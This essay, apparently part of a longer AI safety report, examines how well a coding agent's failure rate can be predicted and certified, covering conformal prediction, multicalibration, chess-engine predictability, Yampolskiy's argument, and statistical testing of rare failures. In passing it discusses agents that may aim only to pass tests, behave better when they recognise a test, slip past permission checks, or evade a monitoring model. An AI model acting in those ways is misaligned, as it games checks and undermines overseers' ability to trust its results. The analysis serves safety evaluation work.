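Conformal prediction achieves marginal coverage with very few assumptions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a common version. Suppose the company wants to predict how many files its agent will change. It builds any predictor it likes from one set of past sessions. It then records how far each prediction was from the truth on 999 further sessions, sorts these errors and takes the 900th smallest. If that is 12 files, a prediction of 40 for a new session becomes the interval from 28 to 52. When the new session comes from the same distribution as the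 other 999, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest, however poor the predictor is.

Now suppose that nine tenths of sessions are on small projects, where the error never exceeds 12 files, and one tenth are on very large projects, where it always does. Intervals of 12 files either side then contain the truth in all the small projects and none of the large ones:

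$$0.9 \times 100\% + 0.1 \times 0\% = 90\%$$

The company has kept its guarantee, yet a programmer with a large project gets a "90%" interval that is always wrong.

Milder versions of this occur in real data. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, applied the method to 4,601 emails, aiming for a 5% error rate in telling spam from genuine messages. Over eight runs the average error rate was 5.75% overall, but 3.64% on genuine messages and 9.06% on spam. When he calibrated the two kinds separately, the rates were 5.10% and 5.15%.

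Separate calibration works for groups named in advance because each group supplies many past cases, but it fails when the group is a single situation. Vovk proved, as did Lei and Wasserman (2012) in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, that a method with conditional coverage under every possible distribution must give nearly useless answers wherever the exact situation has no chance of recurring. If the outcome is a number, the prediction interval has infinite expected length. If it is a label, such as "deletes" or "does not delete", each label must appear in a 90% prediction set at least 90% of the time, so the set contains both labels at least 80% of the time.

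Suppose a group of situations is so rare that the method's data almost certainly include none of them. In one world the agent never deletes anything in those situations, and in another it always does, with everything else the same. The data look alike in both worlds, so the method must treat the rare situations the same way. To be right about them 90% of the time in each world, its prediction must nearly always include both "deletes" and "does not delete". Almost every situation that cannot recur belongs to some such rare group, so the method can't be informative about those situations.

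Strictly speaking, the theorem does not cover text, because every possible prompt has some chance of recurring, however small. The two-worlds argument still has force whenever the data are unlikely to contain the exact situation, as with almost any long session in someone's own folder. Vovk points out that when a situation does recur often, a method can rely on identical past cases.

More recent work has not removed the limit. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the same impossibility in a different way, and *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar results for averages and medians.

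Lei and Wasserman showed that a method can still approach conditional coverage as its data grow if outcomes change smoothly from one situation to similar ones. For a coding agent, that would mean that similar folders carry similar risks. But a single file named "~" can turn a safe session into a disastrous one, so anyone who relies on this assumption needs evidence for it.

A safety case may also need a bound on $p(x)$ itself. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, set a weaker target than conditional coverage: intervals that contain $p(x)$ for 90% of situations, on average. She proved that when no situation recurs, and without assumptions about the distribution, such intervals have a minimum average length that no amount of data can reduce. For Model A, where every session has the same risk $r$, her formula gives a minimum of $5r$ (for any $r$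 up to 10%). The rate alone already gives an interval from 0 to $10r$, because by Markov's inequality at most a tenth of sessions can have a risk above $10r$. Data about individual sessions could therefore at most halve the interval's length.

This limit is less serious for rare failures. If the rate $r$ is one in 10,000, the interval from 0 to $10r$ ends at 0.1%, which may be low enough for many purposes. But $p(x)$ could be higher than that in up to a tenth of sessions, and nobody knows which ones.

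### Guarantees for many overlapping groups

Groups lie between the whole population and the individual. Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could guarantee 95% coverage in every group that contains at least a tenth of all cases, even if nobody has named the groups. A crude solution is to use 99.5% intervals for everyone, which miss 0.5% of all cases. Even if every miss fell within one group of that minimum size, the intervals would miss only 5% of the group. They proved that without assumptions no method can do essentially better.

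The same arithmetic applies to failure rates. To guarantee at most one failure per 1,000 sessions in every group that contains at least 1% of sessions, a developer needs an overall rate of one in 100,000. To guarantee that each session in a set of one million has at most a one in 1,000 chance of failure, the developer needs an overall rate of one in a billion.

Guarantees are much easier to obtain if people list the groups beforehand, and the groups may overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be right on average in every listed group. In Roth and Tolbert's version, the average forecast in each group must be within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the actual frequency. The list might include Python projects, folders with a symbolic link, and all sessions with a forecast of 2%.

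A developer can produce such forecasts by repeatedly checking each group and raising all its forecasts if they are too low on average, or lowering them if they are too high. Each correction makes the forecasts more accurate, reducing the Brier score by order $\varepsilon^2\mu$, where $\mu$ is the group's share of cases. The corrections must eventually stop because the score can't fall below zero.

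The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so the list of groups can be long. The amount needed grows faster as the smallest group shrinks and as the tolerance tightens, and rare failures require a very tight tolerance. With a tolerance of 1%, a forecaster who predicts 0% for every session passes in every group with a failure rate below 1%. Someone also has to think of the right groups. Forecasts that are correct on average for Python projects and for folders with symbolic links can still be badly wrong for the ten sessions that involve both, unless that combination is also on the list.

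Two sets of forecasts can both pass every check on the list and still disagree about many individuals. A method based on *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) uses this disagreement to improve the forecasts. The developer takes the cases in which one forecaster gave clearly higher probabilities than the other and counts how often the event happened. At least one forecaster must be wrong on average in those cases, and the developer can use the count to correct it. Roth and Tolbert calculate that, for two models with a squared error of at most 0.1, about 34,000 cases are enough to bring their predictions within five percentage points of each other on 95% of cases.

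That is a modest amount of data for predicting hospital readmissions, one of Roth and Tolbert's examples. By the same formula, two models of the coding agent that started with a squared error of one in 10,000 would need about three trillion cases to agree within one in 10,000 on all but one case in 10,000. Roth and Tolbert conclude that making many predictions eases the reference class problem for a model as a whole but cannot solve it for one individual.

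### Traits and single acts

Psychologists have argued about a similar gap in human behaviour. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed studies that compared people's scores on personality traits with what they did in particular situations. The correlations seldom exceeded about 0.3, and a correlation of 0.3 means that a trait accounts for only 9% of the variation in behaviour between people. Many psychologists took this as a reason to doubt that broad traits such as honesty or sociability exist.

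Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is too noisy a measure of anyone. He had people keep daily records of their feelings and behaviour for several weeks. One day's record was a poor guide to another day's, but averages over many days predicted each other well, with some correlations of 0.8 or more. A standard formula shows how this can happen. If two single days correlate at $\rho$, and each day adds independent noise to a stable tendency, two averages of $k$ days each correlate at

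$$\frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.2$ and 14 days, this gives a correlation of 0.78 between two 14-day averages. The correlation between single days is still 0.2, so averaging reveals the tendency without making one day easier to predict from another. Epstein's result is therefore compatible with Mischel's.

In 1982, Mischel and Philip Peake replied that Epstein's method showed people to be consistent over time in the same kind of situation, but did much less to show that someone who is conscientious in one kind of situation is conscientious in another. The same objection applies to a developer who tests an agent many times on one kind of task and reports a stable average. How far any of these correlations would hold for language models is an empirical question that research on people can't answer.

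### Many small harms and one irreversible harm

Someone who faces many cases may not need to know about any particular one. The company's costs depend on how much work its agent destroys in total. If it expects 100 bad sessions a month and sessions fail independently, it will see between about 80 and 120 in 95% of months under either Model A or Model B. Life insurers set premiums this way without knowing which of their customers will die.

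This is a good reply if the failures are independent and the company covers the losses. Suppose an update to a popular tool added the file that triggers Model B's failures to every folder where the tool is used. Thousands of sessions could then fail in the same week, even though last month's rate was accurate. If the company does not compensate its users, the low average also does little to help the programmer who loses her work. Barber and colleagues make the same point about patients, who gain nothing from knowing that someone else's precise prediction balances out their own inaccurate one.

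Expected loss can mislead when a harm is irreversible. Suppose an agent looks after the only copy of a company's records, and one session in 10,000 destroys them for good. Each session saves the company $100, and it values the records at $500,000. The expected loss per session is $50, less than the $100 saved, so each session looks worth running. After 10,000 sessions, however, there is a 63% chance that the records are gone. The calculation assumes that later savings could cover the loss, but there will be none if the company can't operate without its records.

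Even here, the company should ask about the rate, because it determines the chance of losing the records over many sessions. To keep that chance below 1% over 10,000 sessions, the company needs a rate of about one in a million. For a catastrophe like the one in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the rate would have to be far lower, and ordinary testing can't confirm rates that low.

The company could run fewer sessions. If its agent resembles Model B and somebody has found the warning sign, the company could refuse the dangerous sessions. It could also keep a backup that the agent cannot reach. The agent would go wrong just as often, but the company could repair the damage, so a rate of one session in 10,000 might be tolerable.

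## Predicting an agent's results without predicting its actions

When Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, plays a lesser grandmaster, a weak player watching the game can't predict either player's next move. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that in any given position this spectator would guess the same move for both players, the one that looks best to a weak player. The spectator can still expect Kasparov to win. This is a real prediction, since a draw or a loss would refute it, but it specifies only a class of final positions, not the moves that lead to them.

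In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will get there, and he would be just as confident if they had set out from another address. For this prediction, he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city and plans well enough to reach the airport.

The passenger's confidence extends to unfamiliar routes, which a success rate alone could not justify. The driver adjusts to differences between trips, so the chance of failure is low for almost every starting point, and the choice of reference class hardly matters. If a coding agent adapted in the same way, a programmer would have less reason to worry that nobody had tested it on her folder.

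A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* replied that this is not strange, because all control systems work the same way. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather.

The spectator also knows something about the moves. In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Yudkowsky, who plays about two games of chess a year, guesses that Kasparov will not allow checkmate on the next move and, less reliably, that he will not leave his queen where an opponent can take it. Suppose Yudkowsky turned such guesses into probabilities for every position, and a computer picked its moves at random using those probabilities. In any position, he would make the same forecast for the computer as for Kasparov, but he would easily beat the computer and lose to Kasparov. Both would sometimes make moves he thought unlikely,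 but the computer's would mostly be blunders, while Kasparov's would mostly be good moves whose point he had missed. His forecasts of single moves leave out that difference, so he needs something else to forecast the result.

### Vingean uncertainty

Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the term *Vingean uncertainty* for an observer becoming less sure of an agent's exact actions, but more sure of their outcome, as the agent becomes more skilled. The term is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write that story.

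Vinge's Principle is that nobody can predict exactly what someone smarter will do, because anyone who could would be that smart too. A person who knew what Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, would play in any position could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Its programmers therefore could not foresee its exact moves, since it played better than they did. They still knew it would try to win, because they understood how it searched through possible continuations and compared them.

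An observer should also interpret a surprising action differently depending on which agent takes it. Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest, so when it surprises its opponent, it has usually found something the opponent missed, and the opponent should expect to lose sooner. A surprising move from a randomised player should instead make the opponent more optimistic about winning. When a coding agent runs an unexpected command, an observer can't tell from the surprise alone whether the command is a clever shortcut or a mistake.

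Arbital allows an exception in simple, closed domains where people already know the best play. No program, however intelligent, can surprise a competent opponent with a better way to play noughts and crosses.

### Yampolskiy's impossibility argument

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents a version of Vinge's Principle as a proof, which he repeats in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). It runs as follows:

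1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

Yampolskiy uses "accurate prediction" to mean predicting specific actions precisely and consistently. He accepts that statistical forecasts can beat chance and that people can often foresee the overall outcome. His conclusion is therefore that nobody can predict *all* the agent's decisions, which is much weaker than it may sound.

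The second step holds only if the person can predict decisions in every situation, including those the person faces. Someone who can predict decisions only in some situations can copy them only in those situations. For example, anyone can predict Deep Blue's move when it has just one legal move, but that doesn't make them as good at chess as Deep Blue. The proof therefore leaves open whether a person could predict what a superintelligence would do with a particular request.

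### Whether the predictor must be as capable

A much weaker predictor can get most decisions right. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained neural networks to reproduce the judgements of Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess programs, without searching through future moves as Stockfish does. In one set of training runs, a network with 9 million parameters picked Stockfish's top move in about 63% of positions, although a position has roughly 30 legal moves on average. A fully trained network of the same size was rated 2025 in a tournament in which Stockfish was rated 2711. By the usual rating formula, Stockfish would take about 98% of the points in games between them. A network thirty times larger reached only 2299.

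These results fit Yampolskiy's conclusion, since none of the networks imitated Stockfish perfectly. They also show that a network can predict a high share of Stockfish's moves and still lose nearly every game. A network plays as well as Stockfish wherever it picks the same move, so the whole difference in strength comes from the positions where it picks a different one. Some of these misses are harmless, because two moves can be equally good, but the rest are enough to cause the losses.

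Being more capable than the player doesn't make a predictor accurate either. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested how often chess programs chose the same moves as people playing online. Versions of Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, and Leela, a program that learns by playing against itself, matched at most 46%. Maia, a network trained on human games, matched 52.9%. Letting Maia search ahead, which makes a program stronger, cut its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) reports a 25% improvement over Maia from an approach that models how players think.

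Limiting the search depth of the chess engine Stockfish lowers its results to a human level, but McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that this does not make its moves more like those of weak players. A predictor can correctly predict how often a player wins and still be wrong about most of their moves. Predicting individual moves, including bad ones, requires information about the player as well as the game.

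### Whether running a copy counts as prediction

Anyone with a laptop can predict every move of a chess program by running a second copy with the same settings on the same positions. A defender of the third step could correctly reply that the person and the laptop together play as well as the program. But the fourth step would then have to claim that a superintelligence is smarter than any person with a computer, which the definition does not imply, because the computer might be running a copy of the superintelligence.

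Yampolskiy also cites two ideas from the theory of computation. Rice's theorem rules out any single method for deciding, for every possible program, whether it will show a given behaviour. Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility is that the only way to learn what some processes will do is to run them. Neither prevents anyone from running a particular program to see what it does. If the harness limits a session to a fixed number of steps, the session must end, and a run with the same random draws and outside responses will show what happens in it.

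For safety, whether a rehearsal counts as a prediction matters less than whether it reveals harm before it happens. A coding agent that runs on a copy of the programmer's folder may delete the wrong files there while the originals stay intact. But the rehearsal takes as much computation as the real session, and because the agent samples its actions, a second run may go differently. If the chance of a deletion is 1%, a single rehearsal will miss it 99 times in 100. The programmer can avoid a second run by inspecting the copy after the rehearsal and, if nothing is wrong, replacing the original with it. This works for files, but not for actions that need a response from the outside world, such as an email to a colleague whose reply determines what the agent does next.

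### Predicting only what matters

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will always make "100% safe AI" impossible. The proof alone doesn't support this, because it doesn't show that any of the unpredicted decisions could do harm. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives a counterexample. A novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't knock over the board, because it has no means of doing so, however well it plays. Similarly, a coding agent with read-only access to a folder has no means of changing the files in it.

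A more general reply is to predict only validity indicators, as Zhou and colleagues propose. They add that people use AI partly to get outputs they could not produce themselves, so a fully predictable system would be less valuable.

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld found that coarse features of a process can be predictable without its details, even when the process seems to allow no shortcut. They studied 256 simple rules for updating a row of cells, each of which is 0 or 1, based on the values of the cell and its two neighbours. They grouped the cells into blocks, discarded some of the detail and looked for a second rule that would predict the blocks exactly. They succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules. One of these, rule 146, produces patterns that look random, but a very simple rule predicts what happens to blocks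 of three cells that are all 1.

For rule 110, the only one of the 256 elementary cellular automata that they knew to be irreducible, Israeli and Goldenfeld found the simple prediction that the pattern 01010 never appears after the start. They call this trivial, which it is as physics. A claim of this form would still be useful in a safety case, because it guarantees that something will never happen. But Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for any property that happened to be predictable, whereas a developer has to start from a particular harm and hope that it is predictable.

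The results of real agents may also be less predictable than Kasparov's. Bjarnason and colleagues' repeated runs showed that a coding agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so an observer may be unable to predict either its commands or whether they will succeed.

Yampolskiy's better objection is that there are countless ways to reach any goal and most are unsafe. In chess this hardly matters, because the rules allow only harmless moves and the players care only about the result. But a passenger who can predict that she will reach the airport still doesn't know whether the driver will run a red light on the way. Likewise, predicting that the agent will clean up the project doesn't establish whether the programmer's unsaved work will survive. The predicted property has to include side effects, and knowing the agent's main goal may reveal little about them.

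### When the aim is uncertain

Yudkowsky can predict the result of Kasparov's game because he knows what Kasparov is trying to do. Someone who doesn't know the thermostat's setting can't predict the temperature of the room, however well the thermostat works. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Yampolskiy quotes, once argued that people might foresee the future under a superintelligence from its values, since it would have the power to make the world conform to them. But people would have to know those values to make a prediction this way.

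Some simple arithmetic shows how uncertainty about an aim affects the prediction. Let $q$ be the probability that the driver wants to take the passenger to the airport, and $s$ the probability that the driver reaches whatever destination he has in mind. If nobody reaches the airport by accident, then

$$P(\text{airport}) = qs \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(\text{wrong destination on purpose}) = (1-q)s$$

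Suppose $q$ is 90%. With a poor driver, for whom $s$ is 60%, the passenger has a 54% chance of reaching the airport and a 6% chance of ending up where the driver wanted to take her instead. With an excellent driver, for whom $s$ is 99%, the chances are about 89% and 10%. Greater skill makes both outcomes more likely, but it cannot raise the chance of reaching the airport above 90%. A passenger who assumed the driver was aiming for the airport would overestimate her chance of getting there by 6 percentage points with the poor driver and about 10 with the excellent one.

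A more skilled agent can also do more harm if its aim is wrong. A poor driver with the wrong destination may give up at a closed road, while a good one finds a way round it. Similarly, a permission check that stops a clumsy agent may not stop a capable one.

If the aim belongs to the model itself, the 10% doubt applies to every session at once. A company that runs a million sessions should then expect the agent to pursue the wrong aim in almost none of them or almost all of them, rather than in 100,000. Until it knows which, it has no reliable failure rate.

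Some predictions are possible even when an agent's aim is unknown. An example on Arbital describes people finding an alien machine and recognising that it harvests and distributes energy efficiently, without knowing what the energy is for. Energy is useful for almost any purpose, so an observer may be more certain of an agent's strategies than of its goals. This does little to support a safety case, because an agent with a harmful aim would have the same reasons to acquire resources as one with a harmless aim.

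Deep Blue's programmers knew its aim because they had designed it. The developers of a language model don't have this knowledge, because training doesn't produce a written statement of what the model is trying to achieve. They can try to infer an aim from the model's record, as an observer could infer that a room has a thermostat because its temperature stays steady when the weather changes. But several aims can fit the same record. A coding agent whose changes always pass the project's tests may be aiming to write working code or only to pass the tests. Developers can tell which from its record only if the record includes situations where bad code would pass. Even then, the agent may not pursue the same aim in other kinds of situation.

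## How much testing a claim about a failure rate needs

A developer who can't tell what a model is aiming for can still count how often it goes wrong. Suppose the company wants to claim that its coding agent deletes the wrong files in at most one session in 10,000. It runs $n$ test sessions, each an independent draw from the deployment distribution, and finds no wrong deletion in any of them. If the true failure rate is $r$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-r)^n$. A rate that makes the record very unlikely is hard to believe, and statisticians usually put the limit at 5%:

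$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 clean sessions, the company can claim a rate below 1%. It needs about 30,000 clean sessions to claim a rate below one in 10,000.

The 95% confidence level means that an agent with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. The probability that the agent's rate is below the bound also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test, so it need not be 95%.

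A good agent can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is one in 100,000, ten times better than the claim, it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 sessions. The company can allow for a failure by planning a longer test. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), which tests whether a model can follow tens of thousands of events without a mistake, puts the number of trials needed for a success rate of 99% at 299 if none may fail, or 473 if one may. Testers must choose between the two plans beforehand. If they planned 299 trials and went on to 473 only after seeing a failure, the agent would get two chances to pass, and the risk of passing a bad agent would rise above 5%.

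### The risk over many uses

The same reasoning gives the aggregate risk in use. If each session fails independently at rate $r$, the chance of at least one failure in $N$ sessions is

$$1 - (1-r)^N \approx 1 - e^{-Nr}$$

When $N$ equals $1/r$, this comes to $1 - 1/e$, which is where the 63% in the earlier examples comes from.

| Failure rate | Clean test sessions needed to show it | Expected failures in a million sessions | Chance of at least one |
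|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 0.01 | 1% |

To show that a month of a million sessions has a 99% chance of passing without a failure, the company would have to test 300 times as many sessions as its users run. Developers normally test far fewer sessions than their users will run, so we should expect users to meet failures that the testers never saw. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that harmful outputs were often rare for a supposedly safe model but would still occur at the scale of deployment. OpenAI has simulated deployment to estimate how common various behaviours are, but, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out, the simulation cannot give precise estimates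 once a behaviour is rare enough.

### Software for aircraft

In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that limit, the system fails about once in 10 billion hours. Running one copy until it failed would take 1.1 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at the same time until one failed would still take 114 years. Butler and Finelli assumed that the chance of failure per input stays constant, and if it changes during a flight, testing takes even longer.

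They also looked at two ways to reduce the testing needed, one of which is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend had continued, programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

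The other is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make similar mistakes. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testers also can't establish independence when failure rates are very low. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, yet joint failures would be hundreds of times more common than if the versions failed independently.

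A developer who relies on a second model to monitor the agent faces the same difficulty. Suppose the agent goes wrong in one session in 10,000, and the monitor misses one in 100 of the bad sessions that testers staged. Multiplying the two rates gives one undetected failure per million sessions, but this estimate holds only if the monitor catches the agent's real failures as often as the staged ones. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) warns that safety layers built on the same model may all fail at once, and that even different models share much of their training data.

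Language models are easier to test than flight controls in that the company can run thousands of sessions in parallel, so 30,000 clean sessions are mainly a matter of cost. Butler and Finelli similarly accepted that testers can verify very low failure rates for a system that gets few inputs and handles each quickly. They calculated that a system with one input a month and a tenth of a second of processing would need only 16 days of testing. It is still impractical to test whether catastrophes are rare enough. Buhl and colleagues' sketch implied a limit of about one catastrophe per 120 trillion sessions, which would take about 360 trillion clean sessions to show.

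### Evidence from before the tests

The obvious reply is that nobody starts from ignorance. Engineers know how they built the system and how similar ones have performed, and Bayesian statistics can combine that knowledge with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much this helps. They described an observer's prior belief about the failure rate by two numbers, $a$ and $b$. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the observer's probability of a further $t$ hours without one is

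$$R(t) = \left(\frac{b + t_0}{b + t_0 + t}\right)^{a}$$

For an observer with no prior information, the probability that a system which has run for $t_0$ hours without failure will run for another $t$ hours without failure is $t_0/(t_0 + t)$. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the observer should give even odds of another 1,000. To give even odds of a billion more, the observer would first have to see a billion failure-free hours.

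The number $b$ works like a number of failure-free hours that the observer assumes before the test starts. If $a$ is 1, the observer gives even odds that the system will run for another $b + t_0$ hours without failing. Somebody who wants that figure to be a million hours, but can test for only 1,000, has to start with a $b$ of 999,000. So prior evidence can provide part of the support for a claim, but at these levels it has to provide nearly all of it.

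Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could justify so much credit for complex software. A developer might point to a method that has succeeded all $n$ times it was used. An observer who began with no opinion should then put its chance of succeeding again at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes that is 92%, which leaves one chance in 12 that the new system misses its target. A mathematical proof of correctness would be stronger evidence, but it applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and the description can be wrong. Combining several kinds of evidence raises confidence somewhat, but in their view not enough.

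The natural source of credit for a new version of a language model is the old version's record. Littlewood and Strigini's objection applies here too. Nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, or therefore of how much of the record to carry over. Credit for restrictions outside the model, such as read-only access, is easier to defend because those restrictions depend on a much simpler program. Similarly, British nuclear regulators' guidelines at the time never allowed a plant's designers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so the designers had to add separate safety mechanisms.

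### What a clean result should do to someone's beliefs

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the Bayesian approach to benchmarks of harmful requests. Suppose a model's rate of harmful output is either $p$ or half of $p$. A clean result on $n$ prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n}$$

This is the likelihood ratio, and the closer it is to 1, the less the result should change anyone's mind. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. If $p$ is 1%, a clean result on all of them cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If $p$ is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, and someone who began with even odds should still give the higher rate a 43% chance.

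The number of prompts needed depends on the standard of evidence. Kaur calculates that, at a harm rate of 1%, 138 clean prompts halve the odds of the higher rate and 458 cut them to a tenth. Testers need 299 prompts to give a model with a 1% rate less than a 5% chance of a clean result, which is the standard behind the rule of three. At a rate of one in 10,000, all three numbers are about 100 times larger. A regulator could also derive the standard from the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds start even, the clean result has to cut the odds to a hundredth, which takes 915 prompts at a rate of 1% and 92,097 at one in 10,000.

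Any budget therefore has a rate below which a clean result is too weak. Kaur calls the most that a single result can shift the odds within a budget the "evidential ceiling". With 100,000 trials, a clean result can halve the odds only if the higher of the two rates being compared is above about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging the benchmark and look for other kinds of evidence. This boundary assumes that the lower rate is half the higher one. If the lower rate were practically zero, testing for a 1% rate would take 69 prompts instead of 138, and the boundary would also halve. Kaur's recommendation would still apply to harms many times rarer than that.

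A single harmful output can be stronger or weaker evidence than a clean result, depending on the failure rate and the number of prompts. When harm is very rare, one harmful output is about twice as likely at rate $p$ as at half that rate, so it roughly doubles the odds of the higher rate however long the benchmark is, while a clean result leaves them almost unchanged. The two carry equal weight at a rate of 0.133% with 520 prompts, and at about seven in a million with 100,000 prompts. Below those rates, one harmful output is stronger evidence than a clean result.

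Above them, Kaur describes the result with no failures as the stronger evidence. That is true, but a single failure also favours the safer hypothesis once the rate is more than twice the crossing point. At a 1% rate, 520 prompts should produce about five harmful outputs, so finding only one suggests that the real rate is lower.

Skilled attackers can provide more evidence in fewer trials. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. A fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts to lower the odds as much at a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign breaks acceptable models 85% of the time, even five failed campaigns provide less evidence than that one. A high attack success rate therefore isn't enough to make a failed attack reassuring.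 The testers also need a model known to be unsafe to measure the 90% rate, and they will overestimate the value of a failed attack if the model under test behaves better because it recognises the test.

Kaur's calculations assume roughly independent trials and a fixed scoring rule, and they use assumed rather than measured harm rates. The result applies to real use only if the test inputs also resemble what users will send.

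### What breaks the arithmetic

A large number of runs may contain few independent trials. Suppose the company runs its agent 100 times in each of 300 folders, for 30,000 runs in total, and the agent behaves like Model B, with one folder in 100 making it fail every time. There is a 5% chance that none of the 300 folders would make it fail, so a clean record supports a bound of 1%, not the one in 10,000 that 30,000 independent runs would support. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 outputs from each model on 90 prompts. That gives good estimates for those 90 prompts but covers far fewer situations than 9,000 different prompts would.

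Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, which has a similar but milder effect. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of prompts per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. If AdvBench had 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, its 520 prompts would count as about 153 independent ones. Developers don't always publish enough to make the correction. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't work out the rate per response. For an agent, each whole session should count as one test, because each step depends on the steps before it.

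Test inputs can also miss part of real use. If one kind of session makes up 1% of real use but is missing from the tests, passing every test puts no limit on how often the AI fails in those sessions, and the overall failure rate could be as high as 1%. To claim a failure rate of one in 10,000, the company has to be confident that the kinds of session it didn't test make up less than one in 10,000. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The benchmarks therefore differ from ordinary use, but they might still resemble real attacks, of which Kaur found no large public collection.

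If a grader catches only a fraction $s$ of failures, $n$ sessions with no detected failures give a bound of about $3/(ns)$ on the failure rate, so a grader that misses half of failures doubles the number of sessions needed. This correction requires knowing $s$ for the failures that matter. If the grader never detects a certain kind of failure, running more sessions will not reveal it.

Finally, users change what they do. Random testing estimates the average of $p(x)$ over the deployment distribution, but an attacker looks for the situations where $p(x)$ is highest and shares the ones that work. Developers also update the model, its tools or its permissions. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes attaching each test result to one exact configuration, so that changing a part cancels the evidence that depended on it, and giving each result an expiry date. Nobody has yet tested whether this leads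 to better decisions, but the 30,000 clean sessions are evidence about the version that ran them.

### Statistical certificates for agents

Several papers from 2026 relax some of these conditions. They offer certificates, which are bounds that hold with a stated confidence if certain assumptions are true.

Developers can often fix the failures they find, so *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that the next session will bring a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. The method also lets developers check the bound after every session and stop as soon as it is low enough, which they can't do with the rule of three. It tracks the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets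 that new kinds of failure have become rare. The gambler is unlikely ever to get rich while new kinds are still common, so large winnings are evidence that they have become rare.

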